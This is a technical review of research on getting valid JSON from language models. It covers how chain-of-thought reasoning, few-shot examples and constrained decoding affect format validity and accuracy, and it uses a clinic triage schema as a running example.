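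The true formatting losses are probably larger than the table shows. Yu and colleagues' program takes the last box that contains a valid label, which sensibly skips first drafts. If no box contains one, it takes the last label word anywhere in the text, and one of the labels is "no". A response that breaks off after "there was no warning" would count as a valid answer of "no". Long reasoning contains many more such words than a direct answer, so this fallback hides more failures under the prompts that request reasoning.

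### What reasoning does to other instructions

In the cases so far, the main problem was finding the answer in a longer text, but reasoning can also change the answer itself. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Thinking Fails*, using IFEval's verifiable instructions and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 harder prompts. In ComplexBench, a model that fails one instruction automatically fails any that depend on it.

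One study tested models ranging from 1 billion parameters up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. It scored only the answer, using the loose score on IFEval, so the reasoning text could not itself break an instruction. With chain-of-thought prompting, the share of instructions followed fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all of them on ComplexBench.

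| Instructions followed | IFEval, no reasoning | IFEval, chain-of-thought | ComplexBench, no reasoning | ComplexBench, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
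| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |

The losses were small when models reasoned in a separate trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on scored 90.2% on IFEval and 69.0% on ComplexBench, at most 0.8 points below its scores without thinking. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 and 0.1 points below DeepSeek-V3 on those benchmarks, respectively, but the two models also differ in their training.

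Li and colleagues then read all the IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see which instructions reasoning had affected. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, putting the whole answer in quotation marks or following Markdown syntax. It also helped with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. In one example, the model had to repeat the request and then name a fashion company in double angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the brackets with and without reasoning, but repeated the request properly only with reasoning.

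Step-by-step reasoning reduced validity when models focused on the content and missed a simple rule. They went over word limits, used capitals in text that had to be lower case, or added something after a required closing phrase. They also added helpful material that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

The clinic's schema contains both kinds of requirement. By this account, reasoning should help a model get the brackets and fields right, but it might also lead the model to write a "reason" of 95 characters. The evidence that reasoning helps with brackets and fields is fairly weak, because it comes from reading cases by hand and not from a measured rate of valid JSON.

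#### The attention measure

To explain the losses, Li and colleagues measured how much attention the models paid to the instructions. When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. The researchers used GPT-4o to mark the words in each prompt that stated a requirement, and then calculated:

```
constraint attention at one step = average weight on the marked tokens,
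                                   over all heads and layers

attention drop = average over the answer, without reasoning
                 − average over the answer, with reasoning
```

In most cases, the models' attention to the requirements while writing the answer was lower if they had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this drop was larger on average where reasoning had made the answer worse, particularly in the early and middle layers. Where reasoning had helped, attention to the requirements often rose at the start of the answer.

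Some of this drop is unavoidable, because attention always sums to 1 and the hundreds of tokens added by the reasoning take a share of it. But extra length doesn't obviously explain the difference between better and worse answers. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and the number of instructions followed. The measurements show only that low attention and broken instructions occur together, since nobody in this study raised the attention to see whether the answers improved.

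#### Attempts to recover the losses

Li and colleagues added examples, each with an instruction, some reasoning and an answer that met every requirement. The effect varied widely between models. On IFEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 79.5% to 87.4%, slightly above its score without reasoning, but Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5%. All four Llama models lost more than 20 points. The examples came from corrected failures on other prompts with different requirements, so the weaker models may have copied features that the new prompt did not require. This risk should be smaller for a fixed schema like the clinic's, where every answer has the same form.

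Letting the models review and, if needed, revise their answers helped 11 of the 14 on IFEval but harmed 10 on ComplexBench. The most consistent method was a separate classifier, trained for each model to predict whether reasoning would help with a given prompt. It raised Llama-3-8B from 59.0% to 69.7% on IFEval, still below the 75.2% the model scored without reasoning. Most of the other models also scored lower with the classifier than without reasoning. For simple instructions like these, leaving out the request to reason would usually have given better results with less computation.

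### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON, while Wu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues mostly found lower validity with reasoning. The results are compatible because the studies checked different text. Li and colleagues separated the answer from the reasoning before scoring it. In the other two studies, a program had to find the answer in the model's full response, so a long response could fail even if its conclusion was clear.

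The overall IFEval score is also a poor measure of JSON validity, because JSON output is only one of the benchmark's 25 instruction types. JSON validity can rise while the overall score falls because the model does worse on other instructions, such as word limits and bans on commas.

The loss also depends on the strength of the model. In Yu and colleagues' results, several recent models lost no answers when they reasoned, while an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 lost an eighth of its answers. A developer who uses a strong current model and reads only its final text block should expect a much smaller loss than these averages suggest, although a model trained to reason can have its own formatting habits.

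The clinic could measure its own loss by running the same messages with the reasoning in each of the three places, or by letting the model reason first and format the answer in a second step. Either test would need a token limit high enough for the longest replies and the same schema check on every final object.

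## Why a reasoning model may keep its usual output pattern despite examples

Suppose the clinic gives its few-shot prompt, with two bare JSON objects as examples, to a reasoning model. The model writes a long trace about chest pain and then gives this answer:

```
**Urgency assessment**

The symptoms could come from the heart.

\boxed{high}
```

The urgency is correct, but the prompt didn't specify a heading or a box. Mathematics training often rewards boxed answers, so the box may be a habitual output pattern, an answer form that a model uses by default because its training rewarded or repeated it.

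A warning that reasoning models handle examples badly can mean that the model ignores the reasoning in the examples, that the examples lower its accuracy, or that it does not adopt their format. Any of these can be true without the others. A model could copy the clinic's JSON perfectly and still judge urgency less accurately than it did without examples. Examples could also improve its judgment without stopping it from putting the result in a box instead of JSON.

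### Whether models use the reasoning in examples

Cheng and colleagues found that scrambling the words of worked examples hardly changed accuracy in mathematics, but they tested ordinary models. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, ran a similar test on two reasoning models. They put up to 128 solved geometry problems in the prompt. A second version kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first problem.

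| Accuracy on geometry | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correct solutions | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, one solution repeated | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, correct solutions | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, one solution repeated | 67.0% | 70.6% |

The wrong solutions did not lower scores with 16 examples, but with 128 they lowered them by 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points. Chung and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models use the steps shown. However, the effect is small, about 6 and 12 of the 479 geometry problems in the MATH test set, and the researchers also found that reordering the examples changes the score.

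Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points from the extra examples when the solutions were correct and 8.1 points when they were incorrect. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain when the solutions were incorrect. The models probably use some of the reasoning, but much of the benefit came from something else, perhaps the questions and final answers.

### Whether examples lower accuracy

The best-known warning is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. The paper advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples, but gives no figures alongside this advice.

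Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, measured a loss of this kind in five models: three from the Qwen3 family and two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. For each test question, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and added these to the prompt, with long reasoning traces written by R1. The tests were AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Accuracy fell for every model on both:

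| Drop in accuracy compared with no examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One example | about 6–16% | 1–5% |
| Three examples | up to 35% | 4–8% |

The smallest drops on AIME are about two problems at most, but the larger ones are hard to dismiss. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the lost answers were wrong or just unreadable.

Chung and colleagues report the opposite trend. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved steadily on mathematics as the number of examples grew. But Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% with 16 examples to 72.7% with 128 on questions about detective stories, and GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76% on geometry. The tabulated scores start at 16 examples, so they show that 128 examples can be better than 16, but not that 128 are better than none.

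The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Chung and colleagues found that examples closely resembling the test question gave worse results than less similar ones on all three reasoning tasks. Two problems can look alike but need different methods, so a similar example may lead the model to use the wrong one. Wang, Liang and colleagues always used the most similar examples, which may have hurt their results. When Wu and colleagues picked five examples at random for each clinical task, DeepSeek-R1's score rose.

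Some recent closed models also benefit from examples, at least when they reason very little. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on a puzzle about a hidden grid with a fruit at each point. The models saw a list of fruits from a random walk over the grid and had to name the fruit two steps from a given fruit in a fixed direction. Accuracy rose substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 examples.

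The researchers had turned reasoning off, or set it to "low" for Gemini, and limited answers to 16 tokens. They also gave the models a written instruction to reply with one item from a list. The results therefore show that these models can learn a task from examples, but not that they still do so after a long reasoning trace. They also don't show whether the models would have copied the answer format without the instruction.

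Examples can clearly lower a reasoning model's accuracy, but the evidence doesn't show that they generally do. DeepSeek's advice dates from January 2025 and concerns one model. OpenAI's guide for its older o-series models was milder and allowed for examples. Both companies' advice concerns overall performance, so it doesn't rule out that a model copies formats well. Developers who use newer models would need to test the effect themselves.

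### Whether models adopt the format

Few studies seem to have measured directly whether reasoning models keep their usual output pattern despite examples. The closest evidence is the clinical comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which examples raised validity for some reasoning models and lowered it for others. But the prompts described the format in words whether or not they included examples, so the results can't show what the models would have learned from the examples alone. The results also don't show whether the invalid answers followed the models' usual output pattern or stopped too early.

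*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) comes closer to the right experiment, but it tests speech-processing models rather than reasoning models. The researchers measured how often answers had the required format with no examples, one example and several, while removing cues from the prompt in stages. When the prompt still included the written format requirements, a single example raised the rate from 66.8% to 98.0% for BLSP-Emo and from 60.1% to 98.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Qwen2-Audio reached only about 57% even with several examples.

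These models learned little from the examples except the format. Their performance on the speech tasks hardly changed, so accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring format.

The explanations below therefore rest mostly on evidence about accuracy, written instructions and reasoning traces. They may explain why a reasoning model does not copy the format of its examples, but how often this happens is still uncertain.

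### Training that rewarded one answer form

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training shows how a habit could form. The box was not part of its format reward, but the accuracy reward for mathematics could depend on it. For each output in a group of 16, the training calculates an advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation
```

A positive advantage makes an output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose all 16 outputs reach the right number, but 12 put it in a box and 4 state it in a sentence that the checker can't parse. The accuracy reward is 1 for the boxed answers and 0 for the others. If all 16 use the tags correctly, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The average accuracy reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the boxed answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the others get −1.73.

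In this illustration, training discourages a correct answer without a box as strongly as a wrong one. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs, not all of them for mathematics. The training template held one question and no solved examples, so the model had little chance to earn a reward by copying a format from examples.

Users may then reinforce the habit of boxing answers by asking for that format. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) notes that the official guidance for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommends asking for a boxed answer on mathematical benchmarks. The researchers used the same request for science questions so that one program could extract all the answers.

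DeepSeek's results give this explanation some support. On IFEval, R1-Zero followed every instruction in 46.6% of the prompts, while the finished R1, which had much broader training, did so in 83.3%. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that R1's structured output was still worse than that of existing models. They expected to fix this in the next version, because reinforcement learning tasks for structured output would not be hard to build.

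However, rewarding correct answers does not necessarily make a model worse at following formats. An intermediate version of R1 scored 71.7% on IFEval before a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning and 72.0% after it. R1-Zero may have scored poorly mainly because it lacked ordinary training in following instructions.

#### Rules for the trace

Users have little control over the format of a model's reasoning trace, even less than over the format of its final response. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with a rule such as "use only capitals" or "write in JSON". In one condition, the rule applied to the trace. In the other, it applied to the final response, where the model also wrote out its reasoning. The models followed the rule in 57.3% of the responses but only 15.6% of the traces. No model produced a trace in JSON,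 although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON rule in 75% of its responses.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that this happens because training mainly rewards the final result, with little weight on the trace. To test whether more training would help, they rewrote traces from GPT-OSS-20B to follow the rules and fine-tuned the model on 238 of them. The share of traces that followed the rule rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After training on another 715, the figures were 44% and 68%. They attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting to training data that differed from the test questions.

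A small amount of training can therefore change a model's usual output pattern, which fits the idea that training created it. But these were written rules, not examples, and the clinic's program never reads the trace.

#### Many wrong formats instead of one

*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) found that a model's invalid answers varied in form, which suggests that a single rewarded form is not the whole explanation. Seven models had to sort lists of 2 to 256 items and return only the sorted list, in the same Python notation as the input. Herbold scored format from 0 to 1, with partial credit for lists that a special parser could recover.

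A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.638, the lowest of the seven models. It was presumably one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, since R1 itself has 671 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, scored 0.843.

The DeepSeek model put some of its lists in boxes, as the training explanation predicts. It also used backticks, numbered the items, wrote one item per line or added an explanation after the list. Herbold calls its choice of format creative. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 0.999, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily damage its formatting. The prompts had no solved examples, but the unsorted list showed the required notation.

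### A long trace between the examples and the answer

An ordinary model starts its answer straight after the last "Output:" in the clinic's few-shot prompt, where the examples make a curly bracket likely. A reasoning model first writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, so when it starts its answer, the nearest text is its own prose rather than the examples. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that models pay less attention to written requirements after reasoning.

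Herbold's results also fit this explanation, since the outputs that no parser could recover came after the longest traces. In some of these cases, the DeepSeek model compared words letter by letter for so long that it ended by explaining how sorting works. But long lists probably lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that long traces caused the invalid output.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed the length of the trace directly. They altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, the rabbits from the Fibonacci problem were "permanently infertile", so their number should never change. A reasoning model treated this as temporary infertility and calculated the usual Fibonacci numbers.

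Qwen3-32B solved 67.7% of the puzzles with thinking off and 37.2% with thinking on. A judge model found that Qwen3-32B had understood the altered conditions in 96.3% of its attempts with thinking on, so when it failed, it had usually understood the conditions and then overridden them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well in both modes.

Jang and colleagues then limited Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original ones. Long reasoning gave the model more opportunity to return to a familiar solution, but it also helped the model solve hard problems. A model might return to a familiar answer format in the same way, but Jang and colleagues did not test formats or examples. They also did not identify which part of the training makes reasoning models rigid.

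Distance from the prompt can't be the whole explanation. In *ReasonIF*, the models followed the rules far more often in the response than in the trace, even though the trace came first after the prompt. Similarly, in *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), when the researchers told QwQ-32B and Qwen3-14B to begin their reasoning with a certain sentence, the models put it at the start of the answer instead, so the instruction still affected their output after the entire trace.

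Examples can also influence the final answer after a model has written its reasoning trace. Wang, Liang and colleagues had models write a trace with an example in the prompt, then removed the example before the models wrote the answer. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but lower than with no example. Removing the example should have made little difference if the trace had already cancelled its influence.

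A written instruction may keep its effect through a reasoning trace better than an example does, because the model can repeat the instruction while reasoning. In the summaries of o3-mini's reasoning that Herbold could see, the first step was always to restate the task. The clinic's examples don't contain the written instruction "return a bare object". If a model keeps missing the format and its trace is visible, the clinic could check whether the trace ever mentions JSON.

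### Examples without traces

The clinic's examples go straight from "Output:" to the finished object, but a reasoning model always writes its reasoning first. The model has to infer that the examples show only the last part of what it will write. The examples also don't show how to move from reasoning to an object with no surrounding text.

*Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that this mismatch matters. In tests of three reasoning models that take images as input, examples with both reasoning and an answer consistently worked better than examples that did not match the way the models respond. The gain in accuracy reached 8.7 points for LLaVA-CoT with eight examples on one benchmark, but it may have come from the extra information in the reasoning as much as from the matching form.

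Chung and colleagues found that examples worked better when the model had written the solutions itself than when they came from the dataset or a stronger model. This sometimes held even when the model's final answers were wrong. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B, so stronger models may handle unfamiliar examples better.

Two other results count against this explanation. Wang, Liang and colleagues used examples with full traces, in the same style that two of their models had learned from, and accuracy still fell. In the clinical comparison, the examples contained no reasoning, yet DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B with thinking on gave valid answers almost every time. Adding traces to the clinic's examples might help a weak model, but it would make the prompt much longer, and a strong model may not need it.

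### Examples read as part of the problem

A prompt is one continuous text, so the model has to infer where the examples end and the real question begins. If it gets this wrong, it may carry facts from the examples into its answer. The clinic's model might mention a rash in its answer about chest tightness, or return three objects, one for each message in the prompt.

Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to a similar confusion and describe two mechanisms. In "semantic misguidance", the example and the question share so much wording that the model treats them as the same problem and copies the example's steps almost word for word. In "strategy transfer failure", the model fails to extract a useful method from the example, or applies it wrongly.

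The researchers' illustration of copying is weaker than it looks. The worked example asked for two four-digit numbers formed from the digits 1 to 8, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question asked about eight-digit numbers that use each of those digits once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18, which the researchers count as a misapplied step.

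That conclusion is correct, however. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums are equal or differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, which is less than the smallest possible sum, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, so both sums must be 18. The model may still have copied the step without a reason, and it also had to make sure that the last digit was even.

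The illustration of failed transfer is more convincing. The question was about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The example showed how to turn such a rule into a list of forbidden patterns. The model skipped this step and banned choosing any two neighbouring chairs, which is much stricter.

#### The remedy

To prevent both failures, Wang, Liang and colleagues split the work into steps:

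1. The model compares the example's question with the new question.
2. It uses this comparison to extract the useful methods from the example's reasoning.
3. It solves the new question with those methods, without seeing the example's reasoning.

A longer version also has the model review and revise its reasoning. On AIME 2025, the basic method raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 42.0% without examples to 48.0%, and the longer version raised it to 51.3%. Some of this gain may come from the extra computation. A majority vote over 32 independent answers scored 52.0%, and voting also scored slightly higher than the longer version for the other two open models on this test.

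The remedy is designed to keep the example's solution away from the final answer, so the model could no longer copy its JSON format. The clinic would instead have to describe the format in words at the last step.

If a model confuses the examples with the problem, that explains a loss of accuracy better than it explains why the model still boxes its answer. A model that copies an example's steps almost word for word is paying too much attention to the example, so it should also be more likely to copy its format.

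### A test that would separate the explanations

An evaluator could measure format copying directly by using examples in a format the model would almost never choose on its own. The following illustrative design uses invented figures.

The evaluator takes 200 arithmetic problems and decides that answers should appear between two at signs. Five solved examples look like this:

```
Problem: A baker sells 12 loaves at $4 each. How much money does she take?
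@48@
```

The written instruction is "Give the final number between two at signs." The model gets each problem four times: with the examples only, with the instruction only, with both, and with neither. A program records whether each answer is between at signs, in a box or in some other form. It separately records whether the number is right, whatever its form, so a format failure doesn't count as an arithmetic mistake.

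The prompt with neither reveals the model's habit. If 90% of those answers are in a box and none are between at signs, the other three prompts show how easily the habit gives way:

| Examples only | Instruction only | Both | What this pattern of at-sign answers would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 98% | The model adopts a format from examples alone |
| 15% | 96% | 97% | It can use the format but needs a description in words |
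| 15% | 60% | 97% | The instruction leaves something unclear that the examples supply |
| 10% | 95% | 70% | The examples interfere with the instruction |
| 5% | 15% | 20% | The habit is stronger than both |

The answers that miss the format can also help identify the cause. If nearly all of them are in a box, the model is probably repeating a form that was rewarded in training. A mixture of forms, like the one Herbold saw, would suggest that the model had lost track of the requirement.

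Small changes to the examples-only prompt could then test each explanation:

- **Training:** Repeat the test with a task like sorting patients' messages, where training is less likely to have rewarded a box. If the model copies the at signs there but not in arithmetic, its mathematics training is probably responsible.
- **Trace length:** Run the same problems with thinking off and at low and high effort. If the share of at-sign answers falls as effort rises, the trace is probably getting in the way. Keeping the problems the same avoids the difficulty with Herbold's comparison, where longer lists also needed longer traces.
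- **Missing traces:** Add reasoning to the examples before each answer, and see whether the model copies the at signs more often.
- **Confusion with the problem:** Present the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, or mark clearly where they end. Count the answers that contain numbers from the examples, or that answer more than one problem.

With 200 problems per prompt, the test could easily distinguish 15% from 95%, but not reliably 95% from 98%. The evaluator should also repeat the test with a second set of examples and a second unusual format, in case the model has particular difficulty with at signs.

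## Forcing the format during generation, and what it costs

So far, only the prompt has specified the format. Many providers and open-source tools can also force the format by blocking every token that would break the schema. The validity rate then seems to measure little about the model, and valid answers can still be wrong. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, enforced schemas when they tested models on queues, trees and other data structures. None of the 1,620 answers they checked from nine models broke the schema, but the best model scored only 0.46 out of 1 on the hardest tasks.

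When every model has a validity rate of 100%, the rate is no help in choosing between them, and the wrong-but-valid rate becomes more useful. But forcing the format doesn't always produce valid output, and it may also change the content of the answers.

### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. In constrained decoding, a program called an engine works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

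```
new probability = old probability / Z    if the token is allowed
                = 0                      if it is not

Z = sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens
```

Suppose the clinic's model has just written `{"urgency": "`. With invented probabilities, and treating each label as one token, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Old probability | Allowed | New probability |
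|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.50 | yes | 0.83 |
| urgent | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| High | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| medium | 0.06 | yes | 0.10 |
| low | 0.04 | yes | 0.07 |

Here Z is 0.60, so the probability of "high" rises to 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. The "urgent" answer can no longer occur. Neither can the fenced answer, because the engine blocks a backtick at the start.

The engine matches characters, not meaning. If the model had put 0.90 on "urgent", 0.06 on "low" and 0.04 on the other two labels together, the new probability of "low" would be 0.60, although "urgent" is much closer in meaning to "high". The prompt should therefore list the same labels as the schema.

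Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, measured how much accuracy can fall when the allowed outputs don't match the prompt. They asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only other words, such as "Good" and "Bad". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%. It stayed at 92.6% when the engine allowed only the two words in the prompt.

### What the engine cannot guarantee

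An engine can enforce only the rules in the schema. JSON Schema can't express Verma's rule that a count must equal the number of listed entities, so a program still has to check rules like this after generation. The schema also contains no facts about the patient, so a wrong value, such as "low" for chest tightness, can pass.

Some engines don't support the whole schema language either. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six engines. They recorded how many schemas each engine accepted and how many led to valid output. These are the results for schemas that describe function calls and for large schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields:

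| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The sixth engine, Google's Gemini, supported fewer than 1% of the large schemas. OpenAI's engine ran with the company's own model, while the open-source engines ran with Llama-3.2-1B, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

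Geng and colleagues measure a compliance rate, the share of accepted schemas for which an engine produces valid output, which shows how far a developer can trust the engine's acceptance. For the large schemas, OpenAI's rate was 100% and Outlines' was 6%. OpenAI supported few features but enforced them reliably, while Outlines often ran past the 40-second time limit. These figures date from January 2025 and the engines have probably improved, but it is still worth testing an unusual schema.

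An engine can also accept a schema but ignore one of its rules without warning the developer. XGrammar let through invalid output at least once in 38 of the 45 categories in JSON Schema's official test suite. If the clinic's engine ignored `maxLength`, the model could write a 95-character reason. Engines can also block output that the schema allows, which llama.cpp did in 18 categories and Outlines in 16.

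Even a perfect engine can't make a model finish before it runs out of tokens. With a reasoning model, the engine also has to stay off until the reasoning trace ends, because otherwise it would block the reasoning too. The system in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) starts the constraint at the marker that closes the trace. If the model runs out of tokens before that marker, the answer is empty.

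Nguyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 600 tokens in most of their tests. Even with the format enforced, only 88.4% of Qwen3.5-2B's JSON answers to GSM8K's arithmetic problems could be parsed, and truncation is a likely cause. The validity rate is therefore still worth recording when software enforces the schema, because a rate below 100% points to a token limit or an engine fault, either of which the developer can fix.

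### Whether the request or the constraint lowers accuracy

Since Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions lowered accuracy, researchers have disagreed about the cause. Asking for a format changes the prompt, while constrained decoding changes which tokens the model can output. Comparing free text with enforced JSON changes both at once.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) varied the prompt's format instructions and constrained decoding separately. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. A prompt could include the format's formal grammar, some examples or both, and they ran each version with and without constrained decoding. The baseline prompt did not mention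 a format.

They counted an answer as correct even if its format was invalid. Averaged over the open-weight models and the three reasoning tasks, the results were:

| | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | – | 55.7% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers, in any form | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

The request lowered performance by 4.2 percentage points, and the constraint lowered it by another 1.6. Using prompts with both the grammar and examples, Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present without the constraint. They conclude that better decoding methods can recover only a small part of the loss.

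That is a fair summary of the averages, but the constraint lowers scores more for JSON in mathematics, the case closest to ordinary practice. There, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points with the request alone and about 11 with the constraint as well. SmolLM3-3B's loss almost doubled, from 11.9 to 22.8 points.

The lenient scoring also hides the main benefit of the constraint, which is that a program can use more of the correct answers. If valid and invalid answers were equally likely to be correct, about 32% of the answers would be both valid and correct without the constraint (0.557 × 0.573), and about 51% with it (0.922 × 0.557). That gain would clearly outweigh the 1.6-point loss in accuracy.

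Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored on average 1.2 to 2.5 points higher when asked for structured output than in free text, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 5.2 points lower. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this came from training on structured output or from something else.

However, GPT-5.4-nano did very badly when the engine enforced a format other than JSON. Its accuracy in mathematics rose by 2.2 points with enforced JSON but fell by 59.4 points with enforced XML, because it filled the XML answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The likely reason is that OpenAI had trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON.

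#### Why a request might hurt

When Lee and colleagues asked for a format, 71% of the open-weight models' answers were shorter than in free text. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong where the length changed most, whether they became shorter or longer. The pattern was almost the same whether or not the format was forced during generation, which suggests that asking for a format often leads a model to skip some of its working.

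Some of the measured loss came from scoring. The researchers first extracted the mathematics answers with a program and found an average loss of 10.1 points. The program often missed correct answers inside the markup, and the loss fell to 6.6 points when the researchers used a model to compare each response with the reference answer.

#### The case that the constraint does no harm

Nguyen and colleagues argue that constrained decoding can't lower accuracy if everything else stays the same. They multiply the formula for one token over the whole answer:

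```
chance of the correct answer     chance without the constraint
with the constraint           =  -----------------------------
                                    Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT
```

Each Z is the share of probability on allowed tokens at one step of the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the chance of the correct answer rises or stays the same.

The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the schema and that the reasoning before it is fixed. It therefore doesn't cover reasoning inside a JSON field, because the engine can change that reasoning. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong form as wrong. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model would write "89,000", but the engine blocks the comma and the model writes "890000" instead. A lenient checker would have accepted "89,000", so under that scoring the constraint turned a right answer into a wrong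 one.

This difference in scoring probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with and without the constraint, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and found that accuracy was equal or higher with it. Part of the gain came from answers that would otherwise have failed to parse. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when JSON was only requested in the prompt, because almost none of its answers parsed, and 86.7% when JSON was enforced. Lee and colleagues would have counted its readable correct answers even without the constraint.

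A constraint can also correct content if it includes facts about the possible answers. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names. Llama-3-8B scored 53.6% when only the JSON format was enforced and 71.0% when the schema also required exactly four letters. One model had listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the stricter schema made it write "oyaa". The clinic's list of three labels could help in the same way when the model reasons correctly but gives the wrong label.

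### Very small models

The strongest warning about enforced schemas comes from Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*. Ray gave 1,000 short problems, such as two-step arithmetic and true-or-false logic, to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models either received a request for JSON or had to fill in an enforced schema with room for only the answer:

| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
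|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Accuracy fell by 8.7 points, but the program couldn't have used most of the lost correct answers anyway, so strict accuracy barely changed. The bigger change for users was that errors became harder to notice, because invalid answers fell from 38.5% to zero while valid but wrong answers rose by 39.4 points.

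The small change in strict accuracy is an average of large changes in opposite directions. Two Qwen2.5 models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, while SmolLM2-1.7B, which produced valid JSON only about 47% of the time when prompted for it without enforcement, gained about 16. A slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. Part of these losses may come from the answer-only schema, which leaves no room for written reasoning.

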